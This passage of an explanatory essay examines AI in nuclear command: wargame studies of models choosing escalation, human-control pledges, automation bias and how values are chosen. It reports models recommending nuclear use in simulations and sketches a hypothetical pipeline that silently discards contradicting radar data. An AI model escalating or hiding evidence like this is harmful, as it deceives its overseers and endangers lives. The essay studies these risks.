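
Part of the gap between Payne's results and these comes from counting nuclear use differently. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, and a game counts as nuclear use if a model used a nuclear weapon on any turn. A model that chose nuclear use 2 percent of the time on every turn, independently, would do so in about 28 percent of such games. The observed rates were 64 to 86 percent, so the format must also matter. A model in Payne's games faced a determined opponent and could lose, and its country was often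 described as a declining power that could not risk looking weak. A single question about a crisis puts much less pressure on a model.

Jensen and colleagues' most worrying result may be how inconsistent the models were. When asked the same escalation question five times, a model gave the same answer every time for only 43 percent of the questions. For 24 percent, it chose a nuclear option on some runs and a non-nuclear one on others. The researchers shuffled the options each time and used a setting that allows some randomness in the answers. Engineers could make a model more consistent by reducing that randomness, but more consistent models are not always more restrained. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent of the eight models on escalation and also chose nuclear use most often.

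The country the models advised affected their recommendations more than the framing did. On average, the models recommended nuclear threats or nuclear use 31 percent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, since countries have different nuclear doctrines and some of the variation may be appropriate. Adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and a possible strategic strike raised the rate significantly for three models, by as much as 8 percentage points. Those models, like the people in the surveys, were sensitive to how the decision was presented.

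### What the simulations cannot show

The fact that no leader has used a nuclear weapon since 1945 does not show that AI is more willing than people to use one, because leaders faced real crises and the models faced imaginary ones. Many people have also approved nuclear strikes in imaginary crises. Payne's games had no human players, and Jensen and colleagues have no human answers to their questions. Lamparth and colleagues compared people with models, but they offered no nuclear options and used models from 2024.

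Jensen and colleagues also had no correct answers to score against, so their results show what models tend to choose but not how often those choices are right. A nuclear threat could be a reckless mistake in one scenario and prevent a war in another. The fixed options also affected the results. When the researchers repeated a sample of escalation questions with "none of the above" added, the models chose it 19 percent of the time. Across all topics, the alternatives the models proposed usually combined listed options or attached conditions to them.

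The models in both studies are general-purpose systems from 2025 and early 2026, and much stronger ones now exist. A stronger model might show more restraint or might only be better at winning. A military would also be unlikely to use a chatbot unchanged. It would train a system on its own plans and connect it to its own data. Jensen and colleagues say anyone who does this should test that particular system.

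Test results are also hard to interpret because it is unclear whether a model treats a simulated crisis as real. If it treats the crisis as a game, it may launch because nobody will die, and the result will exaggerate the danger. A worse problem is that a system trained on thousands of imaginary nuclear crises might mistake its first real one for another exercise.

The experiments give no good reason to think that these models would make better launch decisions than people. They also give little reason to trust a president who has ten minutes to choose from a badly designed list of options.

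### What would settle the question

A fair comparison would give people and AI systems the same cases, information and time. Jensen and colleagues suggest putting their scenarios to human experts as a first step. Researchers could also run Payne's games with experienced officials as some of the players, without telling anyone which opponents were human. Either study would show whether models are more aggressive than people in an exercise, and whether people are more consistent.

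Militaries could go further with warnings by replaying data from past false alarms to officers and to AI systems, and counting how often each mistook them for attacks. But every alarm in the record was false, so a program that labelled every alarm false would get a perfect score. Testing whether a system recognises a real attack requires data from a real attack. A simulated attack would omit anything its designers failed to anticipate, a problem that also affected the Soviet satellites in 1983.

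Even with a perfect warning system, testers would have to choose values before they could score the decisions of people and AI systems. Suppose an officer and an AI system agree that a hundred missiles are coming, but the officer would hold fire and the system would retaliate. To say which of them is right, the testers must decide how much deterring later attacks is worth compared with the lives of people in the attacking country.

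Even if people somehow agreed on the values, they would still need results from real crises to compare human and AI decisions. They would have to put humans in control of nuclear weapons in some crises and AI systems in control in others until the difference was clear. They would measure each group's error rate by counting the wars it started by mistake and the attacks it failed to deter.

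## Do promises of human control keep people in control?

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised in some form to keep people in control of their nuclear weapons. The promises differ in which steps of a nuclear decision they cover, and governments have explained very little about how the person giving the order would know enough to give a different one.

### What the seven have promised

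The Arms Control Association has collected the wordings. Its list omits North Korea and Israel, which does not officially acknowledge having nuclear weapons.

| Country | Promise | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2022 | A human in the loop "for all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions | Apparently warning, advice and execution |
| Britain and France, 2022 (with the United States) | "Human control and involvement" for the same actions | The same steps |
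| Britain, 2022 | "Human political control" at all times | Control by politicians, with no steps named |
| China, 2024 (with the United States) | "Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The decision |
| Pakistan | Supports "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions" | The decision, but to a higher standard |
| India, 2026 | Nuclear decisions "will remain under human control" | Decisions, with no steps named |
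| Russia, 2026 | Human involvement and judgment play "a decisive role" | The whole nuclear field, in general terms |

The first and fourth rows differ greatly. Suppose a program turned radar data into a finding that an attack was under way, and nobody checked it before it reached the president. That would break the 2022 promise on any natural reading, because such a finding is critical to informing the decision. It would be compatible with the statement Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made in November 2024, since a president would still decide.

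However, *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) points out that no government has fully spelled out which actions are "critical". So a government could call the final briefing the critical action and automate everything before it.

The American wording has since become shorter. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) reports that General Cotton, the head of US Strategic Command, repeated the 2022 promise to the Senate almost word for word in March 2025. In its national report to the nuclear treaty conference in May 2026, the United States promises a human in the loop "for informing and executing" the president's decisions, but leaves out "all actions critical to". One officer somewhere in the chain might satisfy the shorter wording. The change may mean nothing, and the Arms Control Association treats the report as reaffirming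 the old policy. France's report to the same conference simply recalls the 2022 promise.

China has also become less specific. Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, notes that China's November 2025 white paper on arms control returned to a phrase from 2021, human control over "relevant weapon systems", which does not mention nuclear weapons. Russia and India have become more specific. As recently as October 2025, Su and colleagues listed both among the countries with no clear official position.

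Congress put a version of the promise into law. Section 1638 of the US defence act for 2025 makes it American policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. It lists three, quoted by Hays: the functioning of weapons, the validation of messages from commanders, and positive human action in carrying out the president's decision. These safeguards cover weapons and the handling of orders, but none requires a person to check the warning or the advice that led to an order. A 2023 bill described by Su and colleagues would have barred the government from spending money to launch a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system.

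Another gap comes from aircraft and missiles that can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads. The United States promises human control for nuclear weapons but only "appropriate levels of human judgment" for conventional ones. Saalman warns that this difference could complicate the rules for systems that can carry both. An air force might install targeting software on a bomber under the looser standard and then load the bomber with nuclear weapons.

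### Resolution 80/23

On 1 December 2025 all seven countries had a chance to vote for a resolution similar to the promises in the table, although India and Russia did not make theirs until 2026. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), better known as resolution 80/23, demands human control and oversight of nuclear command systems until countries have eliminated nuclear weapons. It urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies saying that these systems will not start decisions on nuclear use by themselves, and to tell other countries voluntarily how they carry them out. The resolution is not legally binding and makes an exception for national security.

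The Assembly adopted it by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* names the nine opponents as the United States, Britain, France, Russia, Israel, North Korea, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan abstained, so no nuclear-armed state voted in favour.

RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, summarised the explanations in January 2026. The United States, Britain and France said the text did not reflect AI's potential benefits for nuclear command systems. China's reasoning was similar. Russia thought the Assembly should wait until the nuclear-armed states had discussed the subject among themselves. Pakistan wanted the resolution to cover risks outside command systems too, and to recognise that countries differ in how they run these systems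 and disclose information about them.

The complaint about benefits is accurate but explains little. The resolution mentions benefits only for disarmament, such as checking that countries comply. But it does not ban AI from command systems, so a government could accept the resolution and still use AI to find faulty sensors. The British and French votes are especially odd because the preamble takes note of their own 2022 promise.

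A more likely reason is that the resolution goes beyond what they had promised. It applies to whole command systems and calls on governments to "operationalize" their policies, which means saying what they do in practice. RSIS suspects that the nuclear powers wanted to prevent even a non-binding text from creating expectations about their conduct. The repeated references to eliminating nuclear weapons probably also counted against it.

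*U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) quotes the US delegation's fear of "centralized control over a critical technology". The delegation was explaining its vote against a broader resolution on military AI, not this one. It had supported a version of that broader resolution a year earlier.

### The talks of November 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that the two had agreed that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" that use AI, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

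This agreement covers more than the 2024 statement, which was only about nuclear weapons, but it requires less, because an officer who starts the software counts as "involved". Bessent did not define a major action, and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. At the same summit, Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

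In September, China and the US agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). If an AI system caused a false alarm, a working phone line between them might help more than a shared principle.

On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain will try to agree during its 2027 G20 presidency. Its core principle is that humans always retain control over AI (Prime Minister's Office, 2026, *We need to draw a line in the sand*). The compact would have four guardrails: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers are open about risks and report incidents; independent experts check the developers; and AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

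Burnham worries mainly about AI that improves itself without human direction, and the announcement does not mention nuclear weapons. The announcement's first guardrail would require only that people be able to step in, which would leave them "on the loop". Still, the G20 includes six of the nine nuclear-armed states, and the demand for independent checks goes further than anything these governments have accepted for their own command systems.

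### Whether the promise costs anything

A sceptic could say that promises to keep humans in control of nuclear launches change very little, because no leader wants to give up that power anyway. Herbert Lin, a cybersecurity scholar at Stanford, writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that nobody has seriously proposed letting a computer decide whether to launch.

Lowther and McGiffin came close to proposing automatic nuclear retaliation in 2019, and Soviet planners considered it decades earlier. Both feared that the leader would be dead. A leader who would never share power with a computer while alive might still prefer a computer's retaliation to none at all, so a promise of human control rules out something a government could want. Some opponents of automation also don't object to it on principle. Su and colleagues quote the commander of Russia's missile forces, Sergei Karakaev,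 as saying in December 2024 that replacing a human in the nuclear decision is "currently impractical". His reason was that the technology was not yet fully studied, and that may change.

The sceptic is right that the promise reveals little about a government's intentions. It would be good evidence only if governments that planned to break it found it harder to make, but a government secretly automating its missiles could make the same promise as everyone else, because nobody can inspect the software. The promise mainly makes it awkward to threaten automatic retaliation openly.

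To keep the wider promise, which covers "all actions critical to informing" a decision, a government would need people to check the output of the warning and intelligence software that militaries are now buying to save people's time. The checking would take up much of that time, and the votes on resolution 80/23 suggest that the nuclear-armed states know this.

### Formal and real authority

The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole explained in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997) how somebody can have the right to decide but little influence over the result. Suppose a chief executive has the right to choose the site of a new factory, but only the property department has visited the sites. She will probably approve whatever the department recommends, which means she has formal authority but the department has real authority.

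Their model can be simplified as follows. Let *E* be the chance that the person in charge learns enough to judge for herself, and *e* the chance that her adviser does. If she is informed, she picks the option she likes best, which is worth *B* to her. If only the adviser is informed, she accepts the recommendation. This is worth α*B* to her on average, where α is less than 1 because the adviser's aims differ somewhat from hers. If neither is informed, nothing happens. Before she subtracts the cost of her own research, she can expect

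$$EB + (1-E)\,e\,\alpha B$$

The adviser settles the outcome with probability (1 − *E*)*e*. Each unit increase in *E* is worth *B*(1 − α*e*) to her, so she has less reason to find things out for herself as the adviser improves. The table assumes that α is 0.9 and that the effort of her research reduces her payoff by *BE*²/2, so her best choice of *E* is 1 − α*e*.

| Chance that the adviser is informed | Chance that she is informed | Chance that the adviser settles the outcome | Her expected result, after research costs |
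|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 23% | 0.60*B* |
| 80% | 28% | 58% | 0.76*B* |
| 95% | 15% | 81% | 0.87*B* |

In the last row she is better off than before, and the rule about who decides hasn't changed. But she now makes up her own mind in only about one case in seven. If the adviser is an AI system whose aims are slightly wrong, she will rarely notice. Supporters of the performance view would accept this in exchange for better decisions. Someone who values human control for its own sake can't identify a moment when she gave it up.

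The model fits a nuclear launch badly in one respect. It assumes that a person who knows nothing does better by accepting advice than by doing nothing. A president who knows nothing about radar can still refuse to launch. This gives the president real authority as long as refusing seems safe. But refusing may not seem safe to a president who believes the country's missiles will be destroyed in ten minutes.

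Presidents also depended on advisers long before AI. In 1979 Brzezinski knew only what Odom told him over the telephone, so an AI system might just replace one adviser with another. But Odom called back because other people had looked at other sensors. If one program does the work of forty analysts, forty fewer people are there to notice something odd, though this matters less if all forty were following the same manual.

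### How software could settle a launch decision

Suppose satellites detect a burst of heat over the Pacific, and three programs process the data before the president sees anything.

1. The first program removes false tracks. It classifies one radar as faulty and discards its readings. That radar was working, and it showed an empty sky. The officers on duty never learn that the sensors disagreed.
2. The second program combines the remaining data and reports a 96 percent chance of an attack. The president cannot tell whether this figure rests on two independent sensors or on one that the program counted twice. Nor has anyone been able to check that such warnings are right 96 percent of the time, because there have been so few nuclear crises.
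3. The third program drafts the possible responses and ranks them by how many enemy missiles each would destroy. Waiting would destroy none, so it comes last, on the second page.

An officer reads out the briefing, the president chooses the first option, and other officers carry out the order. People inform the president, make the decision and carry it out, so the government can say that it has kept its promise. But if the first program had not dropped the radar's readings, the president would probably not have given the order.

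Lin imagines a fully automated chain that starts with sensor data and ends with a confident recommendation to the leader. He says this chain "technically satisfies" the requirement for a human in the loop but is hardly reassuring, because the leader has no other information to go on.

The effect of such a program depends on what data it receives. Lin thinks an AI system combining all the warning data would almost certainly have mistaken the 1979 test scenario for a real attack. He seems to assume that the test data replaced the readings from every sensor. But the real sensors showed no missiles, so a program could have caught the error, as the officers did, but only if it received the sensor readings directly and not just the data sent to the display.

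Faster analysis could help or hurt human control. Hays quotes General Cotton's plan to use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". If software cuts an analysis from four minutes to 20 seconds, the president gains almost four minutes to think. But a military could instead shorten the procedure by the same amount, leaving the president with no extra time and a briefing that nobody had checked.

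### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for human control to be more than formal. The *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. The *tracing* condition requires its actions to be traceable to at least one person who understands what the system can do and accepts that others may hold them responsible for its effects.

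The Soviet warning computer failed the first condition in 1983 because it could not take account of Petrov's reason for doubting the alarm, which was that the computer reported only five missiles.

On this account, a person does not need to approve every action. A ship's missile defence might satisfy both conditions if it fired only at the kinds of object the captain wanted it to hit, and if the captain understood it and was accountable for it. Both conditions may fail even when a person presses the button. In the example with three programs, the software ignored a fact the president would have cared about, and the president did not understand how it worked. The engineers did understand it, but they probably saw their job as removing radar noise and would be very surprised to hear that they were responsible for a war.

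Automatic retaliation shows why both conditions matter. A president who carefully studied such a system, switched it on and accepted the blame in advance might meet the tracing condition. But the system would still fail to track the president's reasons, because nobody can fully know them before the war begins.

The conditions are hard to turn into a rule, however. Tracking requires somebody to decide whose reasons count, and a general, a president and a citizen may have different ones. Tracing can also end at a programmer nobody elected. The Arms Control Association reports that Russia objects to putting "meaningful human control" into international agreements because international law does not clearly define it. The objection is convenient for Russia, but the law does lack a clear definition. Lin still prefers "meaningful human control" to "in the loop" because it at least makes governments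 discuss what the human is supposed to do.

### Experiments on automation bias

Even a well-informed person may defer to a machine. Colin Holbrook and colleagues tested this in two experiments with more than 500 participants, reported in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). Participants briefly saw a series of aerial images, each marked as enemy or civilian. They then saw one of the images again without its mark and had to identify it as enemy or civilian. After this first answer, a robot gave its assessment, and participants decided whether to fire a missile. The robot's assessments were random, and the researchers had warned participants that it could be wrong.

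When the robot disagreed with them, participants changed their answers more than half the time, and about two thirds of the time in the larger experiment. Their accuracy fell from about 70 percent to nearer 50. The task was nearly impossible to do with confidence, so wanting help made sense. But participants had no evidence that the robot was any good, and before they began they had seen pictures of what a drone strike does to civilians.

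Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran a much larger experiment, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, and some received advice from a human analyst or an AI system. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this overreliance levelled off among those who knew most. If the same is true of officers, a short training course could make them worse at judging the software they use.

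An older experiment is closer to the job of watching for missiles. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, put 80 students in front of a simulated cockpit. Half had a computer that alerted them to problems and was nearly always right. When the computer missed a problem, the students using it noticed 59 percent of the time, while those with only the instruments noticed 97 percent of the time. When it recommended something wrong, 65 percent followed it, even though the instruments in front of them showed the correct readings.

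None of these participants was a trained nuclear officer, and no lives depended on their answers. But professionals make similar mistakes. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as an enemy missile, and the operators, whose training encouraged them to trust the system, had little time to check.

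People can also make mistakes by ignoring correct information from a machine. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The ship's computer showed the aircraft climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending toward them.

Human control improves the result only if people reject bad advice much more often than good advice, and in the first experiment they had almost no means of doing so. An officer who rejects 30 percent of both good and bad recommendations only adds delay, so counting how often people overrule a system is not enough to show whether their control helps.

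### Lin's case for limited uses

Lin does not conclude that AI should stay out of nuclear systems. He points out that these systems use computers everywhere and that AI is another way of programming a computer. Most serious proposals fall between the extremes of using AI in the launch decision, which he thinks is absurd, and using a word processor feature that finishes an officer's sentence.

Some uses of AI could strengthen human control. The US military continuously evaluates everyone who works with nuclear weapons for signs of unreliability, such as debts, drug use or criminal conduct. AI could sort through this information and flag cases for a person to review. It could also help confirm the identity of someone entering a weapons site, for instance by the way they walk. Hays describes the basic rule of nuclear command as "always/never", meaning the weapons must always work when the president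 orders it and never otherwise. AI checks could help prevent unauthorized use, but a system that wrongly locks out an officer makes it harder to carry out a president's order.

Lin offers six signs that a use of AI is less risky: mistakes have small consequences, companies already do something similar, people have time to review the output, they can compare it with a clear right answer, the rest of the system works without the AI, and people can limit the damage if the AI fails. The table applies four of these signs to some proposed uses.

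| Use | Cost of a mistake | Time to review | Is there a clear right answer? | Can the work go on without AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting which parts will fail | A wasted or late repair | Days | Yes | Yes |
| Flagging unreliable staff | An unfair suspension or a missed danger | Days | Sometimes | Yes |
| Planning missile routes in peacetime | A plan that fails in war | Weeks | Partly, through simulation | Yes |
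| Combining warning data | Possibly a nuclear war | Minutes | Yes, but perhaps too late | Only if officers still see each sensor |
| Recommending a response to an attack | Possibly a nuclear war | Minutes | No | Only if staff keep practising |

Lin says the six signs have no common scale, so he would not add them up into a score. He suggests that the more of them a use has, the more sensible it is. This rule works well for the first three rows but is too lenient for the last two. A program that recommends launches could resemble commercial software and be easy to disconnect, yet still leave the president no time to question its recommendation. When a mistake could start a nuclear war, time for review should be required, no matter how many other advantages the program has.

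The warnings about AI in nuclear systems mostly concern these last two rows. RSIS warns that an enemy could corrupt the training data so that a system ignores particular threats, and that nobody would notice until a crisis. Su and colleagues stress that people often cannot find out how such a system reached its conclusion. Neither problem is a good reason to stop using AI to predict when a pump will break. Lin's most worrying example is outside nuclear command, so no promise about nuclear decisions would cover it. An AI system with authority to attack satellites in a conventional war might attack ones that the enemy also uses for its nuclear forces, and the enemy might then think that a nuclear strike was coming.

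### Minimum conditions

A 2024 UN report on autonomous weapons, which Su and colleagues summarise, lists what countries think a human operator needs. The list includes enough information about the system and the situation, and the ability to exercise judgment, change the system's objectives and switch it off. For AI that informs a nuclear decision, three conditions seem to be the minimum:

1. The leader and advisers know which parts of the warning, assessment and options AI produced.
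2. They can challenge those parts with information that did not pass through the same software.
3. They have time to disregard the AI, and can do so without losing the ability to respond later.

The first condition should require labels only on output that could change the decision if it were different, because people would learn to ignore the labels if a briefing were full of them for automatic spelling correction. The second means that officers keep direct access to separate sensors, and that at least one officer has the job of arguing that the alarm is false. In the example with three programs, that officer would have found the radar that showed an empty sky. The third is the hardest to meet under launch-on-warning, and it is why the Rome Declaration asks for more time as well as a human decision.

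These conditions would make it possible for a wise president to overrule the software, but they would not make a president wise. Governments could accept them for different reasons, since a general who distrusts software and a bishop who opposes killing by machine would both want an officer present.

A government could check the first two conditions on its own systems. Testers could plant false recommendations in exercises without warning the officers and count how many they catch. If the officers caught all of them in 59 separate drills, the testers could be 95 percent confident that officers would miss fewer than 5 percent of similar errors. The testers should also plant false reassurances, and mix in correct advice to check that officers are not just rejecting everything. Su and colleagues suggest that reviews of nuclear fail-safes, like the one the United States began in 2022, should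 also cover failures of AI models. The reviewers would need to have access to secret systems and have no stake in the contracts.

Checking another country is much harder. Satellites can see a missile silo, but Lin argues that they cannot see software and that inspectors would learn little from a visit. They would have to read the code that was running, and a determined government could disguise what the code did or replace it after they left. He concludes that countries should not rely on agreements to limit AI in nuclear command. Su and colleagues are more hopeful about an early ban on autonomous nuclear weapons, such as a drone that carries a warhead and chooses its own route to the target, because they believe no country operates one yet. But inspectors would face the same problem, since a remotely controlled drone can look exactly like one that steers itself.

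The third condition is different because time depends partly on hardware. Lin observes that a country without missiles in silos would not need to launch them on warning, though he takes no position on whether to scrap silo-based missiles. Satellites could confirm that the silos were gone. Inspectors could confirm that a country stored its warheads away from its missiles. A country that needs hours to mount the warheads cannot launch within minutes on an AI system's advice, whatever its software does.

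That kind of delay is risky because stored warheads are a tempting target, and two countries might race to reassemble their missiles in a crisis. Submarines at sea avoid both problems because their crews can safely wait, but inspectors can't follow the submarines or read their orders.

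## Why there is no agreed procedure for choosing the values

Somebody has to decide whether to adopt a rule that people must decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Humanists call human agency fundamental, supporters of the performance view put good outcomes first, and some deterrence theorists put the credibility of the threat first. When people disagree about what matters most, they usually turn to a procedure, such as an election or a court case, but they also disagree about which procedure should settle what AI may decide.

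### Every procedure assumes some values

Suppose a country holds a referendum to choose the values of its AI systems, and one side wins by 60 percent to 40. The losing side thinks that referendums are the wrong way to answer moral questions. The result gives these voters no reason to change their minds, because it is a reason only for people who already accept voting. The government could ask philosophers whether the referendum was legitimate, but then it would need a reason to trust philosophers. This leads to a regress, because any procedure for choosing values rests on a value judgment, and so does any procedure for checking that judgment.

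| Procedure | Some of its assumptions |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | The right people have a vote, their votes count equally, and a majority may bind the rest |
| Expert panel | Some people know more than others about values, and outsiders can tell who they are |
| Idealised reflection | Some changes to a person's beliefs and character are improvements, and others are corruption |
| Market | People with more money should have more influence |
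| Company policy | Whoever builds a system has the right to set its values |

The rival camps even have reasons to favour different procedures. Humanists who value participation will probably want a vote. Someone who cares only about outcomes will want the procedure that produces the best ones, but nobody can identify it without a standard for judging outcomes. A deterrence theorist might prefer a closed meeting of officials, since an open debate could show the adversary how reluctant the country is to retaliate.

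Focusing on power instead of values doesn't avoid the question of which values to choose. The researcher Kate Crawford has urged people to focus less on the ethics of AI and more on the power it serves. Tasioulas replies that her criticism of powerful institutions appeals to equality, justice and democracy. Equality and justice are ethical values, and anyone who defends democracy must eventually appeal to such values.

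The regress rules out a neutral procedure, one that people would have to accept whatever values they started with, so anyone who takes a position on nuclear weapons has to do so without one. But reasons run out eventually in every subject, and some procedures are still better than others. An election that excludes women is worse than one that includes them, and most people can see this without agreeing on a theory of democracy.

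### How a vote can go in a circle

People who agree to vote may still fail to get an answer. Suppose three equally large groups each rank three principles for nuclear command: human control (H), best outcomes (O) and strongest deterrence (D).

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanists | H | O | D |
| Supporters of the performance view | O | D | H |
| Supporters of deterrence | D | H | O |

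The third group's ranking makes sense because a system designed to produce the best outcome might refuse to retaliate once deterrence had failed, whereas an angry president might retaliate anyway.

The first and third groups prefer H to O, so H beats O by two to one. The first and second groups prefer O to D, so O beats D. The second and third groups prefer D to H, so D beats H. Whichever principle the country adopts, two thirds of its voters would rather have a particular alternative.

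A chairman could use this to get the result he wants by choosing the order of the votes. If the first vote is between H and O, H wins and then loses to D. If it is between O and D, O wins and then loses to H. The principle he leaves out of the first round always wins.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no cleverer rule removes the problem entirely. He considered rules that combine the rankings of two or more people, over three or more options, into one consistent ranking for the group. "Consistent" means that a group that ranks A above B and B above C must also rank A above C. He added four conditions:

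1. The rule works whatever rankings people submit.
2. If everybody ranks one option above another, the group does too.
3. The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
4. No single person's preferences always prevail.

No rule satisfies all of these conditions. Majority voting fails to produce a consistent ranking in the example above. The Borda count, which gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place, avoids cycles but violates the third condition. Suppose 60 of 100 people rank the principles H-O-D and the other 40 rank them O-D-H. O wins with 140 points, against 120 for H and 40 for D. Without D on the ballot, H beats O by 60 to 40, even though nobody has changed their opinion of H and O. Supporters of O could therefore add D just to defeat H.

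Elections can be meaningful despite Arrow's theorem, though people sometimes cite him as if he had shown otherwise. Majority cycles cannot occur if everyone places the options on the same line, such as from least to most automation, and likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. No such line fits the example, because each principle is some group's last choice, and the middle option on a line would be nobody's last choice. The political scientist Gerry Mackie re-examined the best-known supposed cycles in *Democracy Defended* (2003) and argued that nearly all of them were mistakes. A large majority of real voters might want human control.

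Officials could also ask people how strongly they feel, which Arrow's rankings leave out. They would then have to compare the strength of different people's feelings, and voters would have a reason to exaggerate. Even a clear majority would not settle who should have had a vote. An American referendum on launch authority would exclude everyone outside the United States who lives within range of American missiles.

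### When guaranteed choices conflict

Humanists might prefer to guarantee each person the last word on some matters and leave only the rest to a vote. Amartya Sen found a difficulty with this in 1970. In his sense, a person is *decisive* over two options if the group must rank them as she does, regardless of who carries out the choice. Decisive control, by contrast, is a power to act.

Sen proved that no rule can always give at least two people this guarantee, over one pair of options each, and also respect every preference that everybody shares. His example was about who should read *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The same conflict can arise with AI. Suppose a brother and sister, Ben and Anna, have one licence for a system that plans its user's life. Anna finds such systems degrading, but she would rather use it herself than let her impressionable brother have it. Ben would like to use it, but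 he would prefer that his disorganised sister had to.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Nobody uses it | Anna uses it | Ben uses it |
| Ben | Anna uses it | Ben uses it | Nobody uses it |

If Anna makes the final decisions about her own life, "nobody" must rank above "Anna". If Ben makes the final decisions about his, "Ben" must rank above "nobody". "Ben" then ranks above "Anna", although both prefer "Anna" to "Ben".

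Anna and Ben could make a deal in which Anna uses the system and Ben gives up his right to it. But Anna would want to stop the next morning, so somebody would have to keep checking on her. Another answer is to ignore preferences about other people's lives. That may be right for Anna and Ben, but it is a value judgment. It also would not work for nuclear weapons, because everyone a launch could kill has a legitimate preference about it.

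Probably the best reply came from the philosopher Robert Nozick in 1974. He treated rights as constraints on what a group may choose, not as part of its ranking. This has the usual drawback that Ben gets the system even though both of them would have preferred the other result.

### Agreement without a shared foundation

People with different philosophies often accept the same rule. The political philosopher John Rawls based his later work on this. He thought that free people would always disagree about religion and morality, even if all of them were reasonable. He hoped for an *overlapping consensus*, in which each citizen supports the same political principles for moral reasons drawn from her own beliefs. Such a consensus should be more stable than a truce, because nobody is waiting for a chance to break it.

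Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, applied the idea to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). He argued that developers need fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse on reflection, rather than the true moral theory, and he suggested human rights as one possible source. A ban on automated nuclear launch seems a good candidate. A Catholic can support it because God gave people a conscience, an atheist because citizens should govern themselves, and someone who cares only about outcomes because nobody can test the machine.

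Tasioulas raises an objection to Rawls that also applies to Gabriel. The claim that people should respect reasonable disagreement is itself an ethical claim, so it "cannot displace the need to take a stand on ethical truth". Rawls also counts only the views of people who are willing to cooperate on fair terms, which settles part of the argument in advance. This excludes a general who thinks that the strong should rule, for example, and excluding him needs a justification.

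The objection succeeds against anyone who presents the consensus as neutral, but it is weaker against the method. The principle that we owe each other rules we can all accept is an ethical position, though a much smaller one than a complete theory of what makes life good, and a government could defend it to far more people.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who co-wrote *Noise*, asks for even less agreement. In the 1990s he described "incompletely theorized agreements", in which people accept a particular result without agreeing on the principle behind it. Judges often do this. The drafters of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights did too, if the philosopher Jacques Maritain was right that they agreed on the rights as long as nobody asked them why. The nuclear powers' promises of human control over nuclear weapons look similar, since governments with little else in common have made them.

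An agreement like this is fragile when circumstances change. Suppose one government promises human control because it distrusts software, and another because it thinks a person must answer for mass killing. If the software becomes reliable, the first government has no reason to keep the promise, but the second still intends to keep it. They can't settle which of them has misunderstood the promise from its wording alone. Sunstein's approach is still the quickest way to get a rule, but a government that wants the rule to outlast today's technology should find out the others' reasons.

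### What people would want if they knew more

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the dangers of superhuman AI, proposed in 2004 that a powerful AI system should work out humanity's *coherent extrapolated volition* instead of following values that people had written down. Coherent extrapolated volition is roughly what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". The system would act only where these wishes agreed.

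The attraction is that nobody's present mistakes would become permanent. If the citizens of ancient Athens had given a powerful machine their values, it might still be enforcing slavery. Today's voters are presumably wrong about something too, and people born later would have to live with the mistake.

"Improved" is hard to define. A soldier who reads every history of nuclear strategy and then spends ten years caring for survivors of Hiroshima might reach different conclusions about retaliation than someone who did the same things in the opposite order. The designers would have to choose which experiences to simulate, in what order, and when to stop, and each choice could change the answer. The improved people might also never agree, in which case the system would do very little.

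Nobody could check the answer either. If the system's output was that wiser versions of humanity would want it to control nuclear weapons, people could not tell whether that was right. Humanists also object that the people who decide in this scheme do not exist. Actual citizens would live under choices that they never made and might hate. Yudkowsky later wrote that the scheme was too complicated to attempt with the first advanced AI anyone built.

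### Voting rules inside AI training

Companies already combine conflicting judgments whenever they train a chatbot. Usually, people compare pairs of answers and say which is better. The developers then train a second program, called a reward model, to predict these judgments by scoring each answer, and they adjust the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. If the people disagree, the scores amount to the result of a vote, although no one may have thought of them that way.

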